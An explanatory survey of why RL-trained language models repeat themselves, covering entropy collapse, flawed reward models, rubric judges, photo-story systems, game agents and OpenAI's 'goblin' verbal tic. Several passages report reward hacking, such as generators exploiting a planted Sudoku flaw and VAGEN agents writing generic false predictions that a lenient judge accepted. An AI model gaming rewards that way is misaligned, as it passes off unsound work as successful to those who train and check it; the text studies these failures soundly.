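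The chance of sampling the line at all explains much of the pattern. In a group of eight answers, a line with a probability of 3.52% appears about one time in four, and a line with a probability of 0.48% appears about one time in 26. If no answer in a group contains the line, training on that group does not favor it.

Training should reinforce loops and stock phrases, like the film quotation, more easily when the generator already produces them. If a generator repeats itself in a few percent of its samples, and those samples happen to score well, training has plenty of examples to reinforce. It has few examples of fresh wording that the generator almost never tries. Rarity matters less when the reward gives partial credit. When Qwen3-1.7B was rewarded for getting close to the quotation, it produced the quotation nearly 50% of the time instead of 10%.

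Whole styles of answer can take over in the same way. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), models were pretrained from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning then amplified one kind of output from the mixture and suppressed the others.

More backtracking after training may mean only that the training problems called for it, so it isn't always a fault. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports experiments with a model that had learned to reason both forward and backward. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem. When 50%, 75% or 90% of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model used it in about the same share of its answers, and its accuracy was nearly perfect.

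### Peaked probabilities

Probability also concentrates on individual tokens. The usual measure is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.90, and a token that is certain gives an entropy of zero.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found that training can lower entropy even when the reward carries no information. They took 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model, gave every token the same reward, and applied one training step to each. Average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85.

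Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9, token B has a probability of 0.1, and both earn a reward of 1. In suitable units, sampling A raises A's internal score by 0.1, and sampling B lowers it by 0.9. The average change is zero, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. But nine samples in ten raise A's score, and translation training rarely samples from the same context more than a few times, so in most contexts the token that was already more likely gains probability.

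With a real reward based on BLEU, the translation model's average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while its BLEU score rose only from 30.31 to 30.73. Choshen and colleagues suspected that the gain came from the sharper probabilities, not from the information in the reward.

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) disputes that more peaked probabilities explain the better translations. When a translation model was adapted to a different kind of text using policy gradients, BLEU-based rewards raised its score by up to 4.5 points, while a constant reward made its probabilities more peaked without improving the translations. Subtracting a baseline from the reward and sampling at a higher temperature during training also helped the correct tokens move up from low ranks. Probabilities still became more peaked in all the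 policy-gradient runs.

Uninformative rewards don't always have this effect. When Clay and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its entropy fell slightly and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 86% to about 32%. On 10,000 varied prompts, random rewards raised entropy instead, and the model broadly lost its abilities. Repeated training on a narrow set of prompts seems to be part of why a model settles into its existing preferences.

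Reasoning models trained with GRPO show a similar loss of variety. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, and its entropy quickly fell to a low level. Its answers became less diverse as entropy fell, and less varied training problems generally made the drop worse. The drop came mainly from tokens in answers that scored above their group's average, as one would expect if training keeps strengthening choices that are already likely.

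This loss of entropy can be avoided. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. The model kept its entropy and scored higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained without the bonus. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) found that many policy-gradient methods reduce entropy by default and that models trained with explicit entropy controls performed better. They also found that numerical precision affected how entropy changed.

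A rewarded token can also become more probable in contexts where the generator never sampled it. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, explains this through the vectors that a model computes for each context. Suppose the generator samples token w in context c and receives a reward r. One part of the resulting update changes the score of any token v in another context c′ in proportion to

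$$r\,\langle \phi(c'), \phi(c) \rangle\,\big(\mathbf{1}[v = w] - \pi(v \mid c)\big)$$

Here φ(c) is the vector for context c, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The term **1**[v = w] is 1 for the sampled token w and 0 for every other token, so the last factor is positive only for w. If the reward and the inner product are both positive, w gains more than any other token in the second context, whether or not it belongs there.

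The vectors tend to point in similar directions. Their average cosine similarity (1 means identical directions) was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. A phrase that scored well on one input could plausibly spread to others this way, although another part of the update distinguishes contexts better and can offset the effect.

### Does peaking cause repetition?

A very peaked distribution makes sampling behave almost like greedy decoding, which produced the most loops in the tests by Holtzman and colleagues. Reinforcement learning could plausibly cause repetition by making the distribution more peaked, but the experiments on peaking measured entropy and diversity across answers, not repeated text within an answer. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning yet hardly looped, so this kind of training does not always cause looping.

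Repetition can also rise when probabilities become flatter, which means entropy is higher. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained models as agents to complete multi-step tasks in a simulated household and online shop. Entropy fell at first, then surged and subsided repeatedly. They collected 1,024 attempts at different points in training and found that the share of sentences repeated within the same response rose significantly during the surges.

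The proposed explanation is that correct and incorrect attempts at these tasks look very similar in the model's internal representations, so an update that makes an incorrect attempt less likely also makes correct ones less likely. The lost probability goes to a wider range of texts, including poor ones that repeat sentences. As the attempts become more varied, this side effect weakens and the model recovers, until its attempts become similar again.

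Entropy and duplicated sentences are correlated over time, and a theory describes how the link could arise. This makes low entropy a warning sign for repetition, but an unreliable one. The evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies probable outputs is much stronger than the evidence that this amplification causes loops.

### Rewards that fail to penalize repetition

Many rewards come from models trained on human ratings. These models can be accurate on ordinary text but misjudge kinds of text that are rare in their training data. Pang and colleagues showed this with BLEURT, a metric trained on expert ratings of translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data had more than 40% repeated trigrams, and only 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens.

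Training a German-to-English translation model with BLEURT as the reward raised its average BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5. But on source texts longer than 180 tokens, the translations became more repetitive as the score rose. One kept repeating "and then, you know". During the first 45,000 training steps, long translations with more than 40% repeated trigrams scored 42.7 on average, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%.

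A gap of 0.4 points between different sets of translations shows that BLEURT failed to penalize repetition, but not that it favored repetition. The score and repetition rose together, but this is only a correlation, since the experiment did not include the same training with a corrected version of BLEURT.

Pang and colleagues tested the effect of a reward flaw more directly by planting one. They treated Sudoku as a text-generation task in which the generator completes a partly filled grid. They trained a reward model on a million grids, half of them labeled valid. The half labeled valid included 500 invalid grids that ended in 7, and no other training grid ended in 7. The reward model classified 99.3% of test grids correctly. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the generated grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. A generator trained only to imitate the grids labeled valid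 got 74.7% right.

Accidental patterns of this kind in real ratings can create stock phrases. In another experiment, the reward model learned from translations in which experts had marked the errors. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, and after reinforcement learning more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU fell from 23.1 to 21.0 or lower. In a different run, the generator favored the word "conduct" and produced nonsense such as a newspaper that "has been able to conduct the military information". Pang and colleagues suspect that blocking one such word would make the generator switch to another.

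Translations still became repetitive when BLEURT was the reward, even with a large KL penalty. One reason may be that the penalty keeps the generator close to its likelihood-trained version, which can itself give repetitive text a high probability.

Penalizing repetition can also go wrong if the reward uses a lack of repetition as a proxy for quality. In a second Sudoku experiment, nearly every invalid grid in the reward model's training data repeated a number among its last nine numbers. The generator learned to avoid such repeats, but 92.8% of the grids that avoided them were still invalid.

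### Story writing with a rubric

Newer rewards often come from a language model that judges text against a list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used two versions of this method to train Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In the standard version, the judge gives each story an absolute score against the full rubric, which stays the same throughout training.

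Rubric Curriculum RL uses a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The generator writes eight stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the total weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with three criteria the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

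The 100-step interval came from a test in which Motwani and colleagues trained models on a single criterion. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

The original model scored 11.51 on a benchmark's measure of n-gram repetition. Training with the fixed rubric raised this to 13.58, while Rubric Curriculum RL lowered it to 7.52. The benchmark uses its own scale, so these figures aren't comparable with the scores between zero and one given earlier. Three professional annotators preferred the Rubric Curriculum RL stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, so the drop in repetition did not reduce story quality.

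This is a controlled comparison of two complete training methods on the same starting model. It is good evidence that the design of the reward affects repetition, but it can't show which part is responsible, because the new method changed both how the judge scored stories and the order in which criteria appeared. The new method also kept 93% of the model's initial entropy, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric.

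Motwani and colleagues attribute the extra repetition to judges that are insensitive to repeated wording. This is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier finding that model judges sometimes prefer padded lists. Pairwise comparison has a clear advantage over absolute scoring when most stories score close to the maximum, because absolute scores then barely distinguish them, whereas win rates always average one half and still reward small differences. But pairwise comparison can directly discourage repetition only if the judge is at least slightly more likely to choose the less repetitive story. If Motwani and colleagues are right about the cause, even a 4-billion-parameter judge may be better at detecting repetition when it sees two stories side by side.

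### Text written after the answer

A reward for a correct final answer does not penalize what the generator writes after finding it. The generator can check the result three more times and receive the same reward if the answer doesn't change. Some training rewards also increase with length, and a model can then lengthen its answers by repeating itself, but unnecessary text can grow even without this incentive.

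Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using GRPO with rewards for correct answers and proper format. They split each chain of thought into sentences and used a program to find the sentence where the correct answer first appeared. They counted checking-related words before and after that point. Both counts rose during training, along with accuracy on AIME 2024. Among responses to the same prompt, successful ones also restated their final answer more often than unsuccessful ones.

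GRPO can strengthen this habit because it gives the whole output one advantage (its reward relative to its group), so sentences written after the answer get the same push as those that led to it. The push has a lasting effect only if extra checking is more common in successful outputs. Suppose that four of eight sampled answers are correct, and that each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If two correct answers and two wrong ones end with a redundant check, the pushes cancel. If three correct answers and one wrong one do, the net push toward checking is 3 − 1 = 2. Wei and colleagues found a difference of this kind in restated answers.

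Accuracy and checking rose together in the Qwen3-4B-Base run, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Some of the checking may have helped, for instance by keeping the model from abandoning a correct answer. Checking also increased before the answer appeared, where it is more likely to be useful. A flat penalty on length would discourage checking both before and after the answer.

Wei and colleagues propose a remedy called Dynamic Rollout Editing, which targets only the later text in a rollout (an output sampled during training). Starting from the sentence where the correct answer first appears, the program looks for a point where the model can stop thinking and still give that answer. It cuts the remaining thoughts, has the model write a new final response, and keeps the edited version only if that response is correct. The edited version then joins the original in the same GRPO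 group with a score of 1. Originals score 0 if correct and −1 if incorrect.

Because the original now compares badly with its shorter copy, training would ordinarily also make the useful reasoning they share less probable. The method prevents this by leaving the shared part of the original out of the update, so only the text after the cut loses probability.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on three models that had already learned to reason. The table gives the average chain-of-thought length across three AIME exams, a science test and a programming test, as a share of the original model's.

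| Model | Plain GRPO | GRPO with a length penalty | Dynamic Rollout Editing | Accuracy, original → edited training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 96% | 98% | 72% | 71.82% → 72.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 96% | 78% | 63.62% → 63.86% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 91% | 94% | 75% | 80.76% → 79.78% |

This controlled comparison shows that training can remove about a quarter of the reasoning text with little change in accuracy. On a selection of AIME 2024 problems, most of the reduction was in text after the correct answer had appeared, which supports the view that much of that text was unnecessary.

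The table is weaker support for the idea that GRPO created the excess, because plain GRPO slightly shortened the reasoning of all three models. The growth in checking occurred in a base model that was still learning to reason, whereas these models had acquired their habits in earlier training. An answer-only reward can therefore leave unnecessary checking in place without always adding more.

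## Why do similar consecutive inputs produce repeated sentences?

Some generators write one output for each of a series of related inputs, such as a sentence for each photo in an album. If neighboring photos look alike, their sentences can come out nearly the same, even though each would be acceptable alone. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes A Good Story?*, noticed this in systems that write a five-sentence story about five photos. The systems were trained on VIST, a collection of about 10,000 Flickr albums with human-written stories.

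Three of the systems used reinforcement learning. *No Metrics Are Perfect* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced AREL, which takes its reward from a second network that learns to tell human sentences from generated ones. HSRL, from *Hierarchically Structured Reinforcement Learning for Topically Coherent Visual Story Generation* (Huang, Gan and colleagues, 2018), picks a topic for each photo and then writes a sentence on it. BLEU-RL, a baseline that Hu and colleagues built, uses the BLEU score of each sentence as its reward. The table shows what each system wrote for one album of a crowd in a street.

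| Photo | AREL | HSRL | BLEU-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | there were a lot of people there | we went to the local park to celebrate the day | the crowd gathered for the event |
| 2 | there was a lot of people there | there were many people dressed up in costumes | there were many people there |
| 3 | there were many people there | there were many people dressed up in costumes | we had a lot of people there |
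| 4 | there were a lot of people there | there were many people there | a lot of people were protesting |
| 5 | the streets were filled with people | they had a great time and the crowd was very excited | the streets were very tall |

No sentence here repeats a trigram within itself. Pooling the trigrams of each system's five sentences gives repetition scores of 0.41 for AREL, 0.24 for HSRL and 0.13 for BLEU-RL. The BLEU-RL score understates the repetition, because its sentences for photos 2 and 3 have almost the same meaning in different words.

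Hu and colleagues concluded that the three systems could not identify the differences between similar photos. The photos did contain details worth mentioning. Another system, which they trained with a reward they designed, wrote about signs and flags in the same album.

### How similar photos lead to the same sentence

AREL is the easiest case to follow. An image-recognition network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and an encoder combines these with information from the neighboring photos into one vector per photo. Five copies of the same decoder then write the five sentences in parallel. Each copy works only from its own photo's vector, so the sentence for photo *i* is approximately

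$$y_i = \arg\max_y \; p_\theta(y \mid h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector for that photo. The other four sentences do not appear in the formula. If two photos had the same vector, they would get the same sentence.

When two photos have nearly equal vectors, the generator usually writes the same sentence for both. Suppose that for one photo the sentence "there were many people there" has a probability of 5%, and the second most likely, a sentence about flags, has 3%. The next photo gets the flag sentence only if the change in the vector raises that sentence's probability relative to the vague one's by a factor of more than 5/3. A flag in one corner may not change the vector that much.

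The vague sentence ranks first because it is a good hedge when the generator can't determine the details. The second photo leaves about as much uncertainty as the first, so the same sentence is the best hedge for both.

The reward then has to make repetition costly, and a reward computed sentence by sentence cannot do this. AREL's reward network scores each sentence together with its own photo, and BLEU-RL also scores sentences separately. The expected reward for a story is therefore a sum,

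$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_i, x_i)\big]$$

where $x_i$ is the photo. Each term depends on one sentence only. Suppose that the vague sentence earns 0.30 for each of two similar photos, and that the best alternative for the second photo earns 0.28. Writing the vague sentence twice earns 0.60, and varying it earns 0.58. If the reward also subtracted an amount λ for a repeated sentence, varying would win as soon as λ exceeded 0.02.

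BLEU clips its counts, so it would penalize some of this repetition if it scored the whole story as one text. When it scores each sentence separately, the count restarts with every photo, so "we had a great time" can receive full credit twice.

Still, Wang and colleagues had good reason to score sentences separately, because the partial rewards guided the generator better than one score for the whole story.

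AREL's reward indirectly discourages overused sentences. The reward network learns to give high scores to human sentences and low scores to generated ones, so if "there were a lot of people there" appears more often in generated stories than in human ones, its score should fall. But this depends only on how often a sentence appears across the whole dataset. A sentence could appear about as often in generated stories as in human ones and still be concentrated in a few stories. The reward network could not detect this because it scores one sentence at a time.

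The explanation fits the other two systems, HSRL and BLEU-RL, less well, although HSRL wrote the line about costumes twice in a row. In both systems, the part that plans the next sentence receives the decoder's internal state from the end of the previous sentence, so two identical photos would not produce identical states. HSRL's training also applies one reward difference to all the sentences in a story, so its reward is not clearly sentence-by-sentence.

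A record of the previous sentence helps only if the generator has learned to use it to avoid repetition. The record might even increase repetition through the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured, although their language models had access to every earlier word. HSRL's planning step can also lead to filler. One of the topics it learned consists of "great time" sentences, and nothing in the design prevents it from choosing that topic for two photos in a row.

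### Does the reward cause the repetition?

The evidence linking similar photos to repeated sentences consists of a few printed stories and what Hu and colleagues noticed while reading the output. They did not measure how similar the photos in each album were or check whether repetition rose with similarity.

The diversity score measures repetition between sentences. It is one minus the BLEU overlap between a sentence and the earlier sentences of the same story, multiplied by 100, so a higher score means less repetition. The likelihood-trained model scored 30.76, and BLEU-RL, which has the same architecture, scored 30.41. HSRL scored 33.27 and AREL scored 34.98, but these systems differ from the likelihood-trained model in more than their rewards.

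The near tie suggests that the repetition was already there after likelihood training and that the BLEU reward preserved it. This evidence is weak because the reward seems to have changed the model very little. BLEU-RL gave equal weight to the reward and to continued training on human stories, and its score on BLEU-4, a standard version of the rewarded metric, rose only from 14.3 to 14.4. The diversity score can also miss repetition. A BLEU-RL story that ended with "at the end of the night, we had a great time" twice in a row scored 37.10, well above the system's average.

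Hu and colleagues' relevance score changed more. It gives extra credit for naming things that people mentioned when they wrote about the same photo, and it fell from 5.46 for the likelihood-trained model to 2.17 for BLEU-RL. So the BLEU reward may have made the sentences more generic without making them more alike, as one would expect if it encouraged hedging in a model that was already repetitive.

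Stronger pressure from an overlap metric can produce repetition. Wang and colleagues tried training with METEOR, a metric similar to BLEU, as the reward. One of the resulting stories they printed had an average METEOR score of 40.2, compared with about 35 for the ordinary systems, but it was nonsense. Its last two sentences both read "The and it were to be the", differing only by a comma. Huang and colleagues also warn that training on the reward alone leads to simple, nonsensical text that scores well, so they mixed in likelihood training.

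An experiment could separate these effects by training three copies of one likelihood-trained storytelling model for the same number of steps. One copy would continue with likelihood training, one would receive a reward for each sentence, and one would receive a reward based on the same metric computed over the whole story. Each copy would then write stories for sets of five photos with controlled levels of similarity, from one photo repeated five times to five photos from unrelated albums. Human stories for the same sets would provide a baseline, since people presumably also repeat themselves more when the photos are more similar.

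For each reward-trained copy, the researchers could fit

$$\text{repetition} = a + b\,s + c\,T + d\,sT$$

where *s* is the average similarity of neighboring photos, and *T* is 1 for stories from the reward-trained copy and 0 for stories from the copy that continued with likelihood training. A positive *b* would confirm that similar photos lead to repetition without any reward. A positive *c* would mean that the reward increases repetition whatever the photos, and a positive *d* that it does more damage when the photos are alike. If *d* were clearly smaller for the whole-story reward than for the sentence-by-sentence one, the missing link between sentences would be the likely cause.

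If a generator keeps a record of earlier text, the researchers also need to test whether it is copying that text. They could replace the stored state with one from an unrelated story before the model writes the next sentence. If the repetition continued, the photos would be the cause, and if it stopped, the model was probably copying its earlier text.

### Reusing a sentence that once earned a reward

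Agents that play games also receive similar inputs from turn to turn, because one move usually changes only a small part of the scene. In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that reads both images and text, on grid puzzles, navigation and simulated robot tasks. On each turn, the model had to describe the current scene and predict how it would look after the next move. For most tasks, a language-model judge compared the description and the prediction with the true positions of the objects. Each could earn a reward of up to 0.5, and completing the task earned 10.

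Agents began to repeat sentences that had earned high rewards, even in states where those sentences were wrong. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a small grid of ice to reach a gift without falling into a hole. Early in training, the agent's predictions described specific moves and obstacles. Late in training, the agent wrote "The player will be at the position of the gift" both when this was correct and when the gift was actually above and to the right of the player.

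This sentence resembles the "great time" captions. It is correct whenever the agent's next moves reach the gift, wherever the player started, so it is a reasonable guess in many states. But the judge had access to the true positions, so a wrong prediction should have earned nothing. Wang and colleagues report that agents found generic answers that satisfied the judge without much reasoning about the state. The flaw was therefore the judge's leniency, not the lack of a comparison between turns. The problem was also worse with a training method that gives each turn its own credit, which is good at raising the reward whether or not the reward is sound.

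Repeated wording was sometimes acceptable because the key word still changed with the state. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the trained agent wrote "then push the box left to the target" in one state and "then push the box right to the target" in its mirror image.

*VAGEN* penalizes a frequently repeated sentence only when it is inaccurate or incomplete. A language model first converts the agent's statement into a structured list of objects and positions. A program then compares the list with the truth and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the statement is both accurate and complete. Another program tracks the agent's most frequent sentences. In Sokoban, a statement lost 0.1 if it matched one of those sentences and its F1 score was below 0.7.

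The ablations test the judge's reward and the turn-by-turn credit method, so they do not show how much the penalty contributed. Even without the judge's reward, the agents' language became shorter and more uniform during training, so that reward can explain why a particular false sentence spread, but not the whole drift toward templates.

### Reasoning that hardly depends on the input

An agent can also vary its wording between attempts at the same task while writing much the same thing for every task. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this template collapse and reports it in agents trained with several reinforcement-learning methods on puzzles, mathematics and other tasks.

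Entropy alone cannot detect the problem. Let X be everything the agent has in its context before it reasons, and let Z be the reasoning it writes. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = H(Z \mid X) + I(X; Z)$$

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies across attempts at the same input. The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how well the input can be identified from the reasoning.

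Suppose an agent is given one of two puzzles and writes one of two paragraphs of reasoning. If each puzzle always gets its own paragraph, H(Z) is 0.69, H(Z | X) is zero, and the mutual information is 0.69. If the agent picks a paragraph at random for either puzzle, H(Z) and H(Z | X) are both 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. The second agent's reasoning is more varied for any one puzzle, but it contains no information about the puzzle. Mutual information therefore formalizes the rough test for generic filler.

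The exact value is impossible to calculate for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from the attempts that training already produces. They take a batch of P inputs with G pieces of reasoning for each, and have the agent's own model calculate how probable each piece would be under every input in the batch. The simplest estimate is retrieval accuracy, the share of pieces that are most probable under the input they came from. With 64 inputs, guessing would be right 1.56% of the time. A finer estimate is

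$$\hat I = \frac{1}{PG} \sum_{i,k} \frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|} \left[ \log p(Z_{i,k} \mid X_i) - \log \frac{1}{P} \sum_{j} p(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j) \right]$$

where $Z_{i,k}$ is the *k*-th piece of reasoning for input *i* and $|Z_{i,k}|$ is its length in tokens. The difference in brackets is close to zero if the reasoning is about as probable under the average input as under its own.

In ordinary training of Qwen2.5-3B, retrieval accuracy fell early, before the success rate did, while the variety within each input stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the estimate had a correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

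A correlation of 0.39 leaves many exceptions. In one set of Sokoban runs, choosing training puzzles by response length gave a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 but a success rate of only 16%, while another selection rule gave 0.36 and 45%. Reasoning that merely restates a puzzle would be easy to match to that puzzle but wouldn't help solve it.

The measure could also miss the kind of repetition seen in the photo stories. From the second turn on, the agent's context includes its own earlier reasoning. If the agent copied that reasoning word for word, the copy would be very probable under its own context and improbable under the other contexts, so it would look strongly dependent on the input. Conversely, a batch of nearly identical puzzles would lower retrieval accuracy even if the agent reasoned well about each.

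*RAGEN-2* traces template collapse to tasks on which all attempts earn about the same reward. Such attempts give training little basis for preferring one piece of reasoning to another. For a given input x, the part of the gradient that comes from the reward, g(x), has the limit

$$\|g(x)\| \le C \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R \mid X = x)}$$

Here Var(R | X = x) is the variance of the reward among attempts at that input, and C reflects how strongly the model's weights affect the probabilities of the attempts. This limit does not apply to the gradients from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus. When Wang and colleagues sorted inputs into six groups by reward variance, the reward's part of the gradient grew with the variance, while the part from these two terms stayed flat. They argue that on low-variance inputs the two terms dominate the gradient and reduce the differences between the model's responses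 to different inputs.

The experiments are better evidence that reward variance matters than that it works in this way. Four runs each trained on a different quarter of the Sokoban puzzles, ranked by reward variance. The runs on the two highest-variance quarters reached success rates of 21.1% and 19.5%, compared with 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. The mutual-information estimate fell steadily from 0.95 to 0.73.

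In a similar comparison, training on low-variance puzzles instead of high-variance ones cut retrieval accuracy from 0.89 to 0.47 and raised entropy from 1.47 to 5.31. This was template collapse, as the reasoning for each puzzle had become more varied but less related to that puzzle.

It is less clear whether the KL penalty contributes to this. The penalty pulls the agent toward the original model's answers, which depend on the input. In another *RAGEN-2* comparison, mutual information stayed stable in runs with KL or entropy regularization as the intervention, but fell in the ordinary run. Puzzle difficulty may also explain part of the result. Solving a Sokoban puzzle earns 10 points, so reward variance is highest for puzzles that the agent solves on some attempts and fails on others, and these may be the best ones to learn from.

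The proposed remedy works under either explanation. Before each update, the program ranks the inputs by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. In one Sokoban run, this kept about three of every eight puzzles. The filter doesn't change the reward or the decoding. Each training step took 26% to 41% less time because fewer attempts went into each update.

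With filtering, Qwen2.5-3B's best success rate rose from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on a version of FrozenLake with slightly unpredictable moves. On two mathematics tasks where the model already succeeded more than 90% of the time, the rate rose by 0.6 points on one and did not change on the other. Across 40 combinations of model, training method and task, the best success rate rose in 30, stayed the same in 2 and fell in 8, by at most 3 points.

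The filter depends on reward variance being informative. When Wang and colleagues made most moves in FrozenLake random, the filter lost its advantage because rewards then varied by luck. It hurt performance in another setting, where all inputs had similar variance and ranking them by it meant little.

### Copying earlier turns in a conversation

In a long conversation, consecutive inputs are almost the same because each contains the whole conversation so far plus one new message. Kuaishou GameMind Lab's *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes models that play characters in a game. The developers fine-tuned Qwen3 models on simulated conversations in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the characters and another model played the users. The fine-tuned model sometimes copied its earlier lines word for word.

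The developers used reinforcement learning to correct this, with a reward that compares each reply with the character's previous ones. A program splits the texts into sentences and removes the spaces. For every pair of a new sentence *a* and an old sentence *b*, it then computes

$$J(a,b) = \frac{|G(a) \cap G(b)|}{|G(a) \cup G(b)|}$$

where G is the set of all pairs of adjacent characters in a sentence. If any pair of sentences scores above 0.4, the reply earns zero. It also earns zero if it breaks the formatting rules or if its spoken part is empty or longer than 100 characters. A reply that passes all three tests earns 1, so good formatting cannot make up for repetition.

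The measure is stricter than a trigram count. "There were many people there" and "a lot of people were there" share no word trigram, but they share 12 of their 23 distinct character pairs, which gives a score of 0.52. The second sentence would therefore fail if the character had already used the first. "The place was packed" would pass with a score of 0.14, although it means much the same.

The table gives the diversity scores of two model sizes at each stage, for general characters and for characters from the game's world. Higher scores mean less repetition.

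| Model and characters | Original model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general | 80.91 | 85.23 | 94.92 |
| 8B, game world | 61.48 | 88.08 | 98.04 |
| 4B, general | 46.77 | 85.17 | 93.44 |
| 4B, game world | 36.73 | 84.87 | 95.85 |

Fine-tuning made the original models repeat themselves less, and reinforcement learning reduced the repetition further. The contrast with the photo stories supports the idea that repetition depends partly on whether the reward compares an output with the previous ones.

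These scores are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because the benchmark measures diversity in almost the same way as the reward used to train the models. It splits replies into sentences, compares adjacent pairs of characters or words, and gives full marks up to the same limit of 0.4. Kuaishou GameMind Lab did not ask readers whether the conversations felt less repetitive. The limit on length may also have helped, since a shorter reply has fewer sentences that could match an earlier one.

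The improvement persisted after distillation, in which the developers trained the original 8B model to imitate the role-play model while restoring general skills such as using software tools. The student wrote its own replies and received feedback on each token based on the role-play model's probabilities. It scored 95.96 for general characters, slightly above its teacher. Pipis and colleagues studied reasoning students that looped far more than their teachers, but those students had learned from finished texts instead of from feedback on their own. This difference in training could help explain the different results, although the tasks and the kinds of repetition were also very different.

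A strict limit on overlap could make it harder for a character to recall facts, because mentioning a name or a promise again often means reusing words. Scores for remembering earlier facts fell after reinforcement learning in three of the four comparisons, for example from 82.41 to 80.50 for the 8B model with general characters, and rose in the fourth. The developers tested the game-world characters five times, and those scores varied so much between runs that the changes could be due to chance.

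## Why do chat assistants overuse the same phrases?

A reward that compares a reply with earlier ones in the same conversation can't detect a stock phrase that appears once in each of a million conversations. OpenAI ran into this problem when its models began mentioning goblins.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the fullest account of a stock phrase by a developer with access to the training records. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked ChatGPT's answers for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time.

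The creatures multiplied again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options, called Nerdy, accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The number of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it:

$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

The instructions for this personality explain part of the gap, since they told the model to use language playfully and enjoy the world's strangeness. But mentions of goblins had also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It compared the rewards for reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the rewards for outputs on the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it favored outputs with the creature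 words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how many responses contained the words or how much extra reward they earned.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. For example, if mentions had tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers, they would also have roughly tripled in other answers, perhaps from 0.01% to 0.03%. This may have happened because rewarding a token also raises its probability in similar contexts, as Tomihari describes.

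The habit of mentioning goblins could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reused model outputs as examples for likelihood training. Many of the examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins or gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

It is unclear how much this reuse added. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining models on their own outputs rarely amplified their existing traits with likelihood training, but often did with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the other, without a separate reward model. The reused examples may therefore have sustained the mentions of goblins more than they increased them.

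OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex, its programming assistant, to suppress these mentions.

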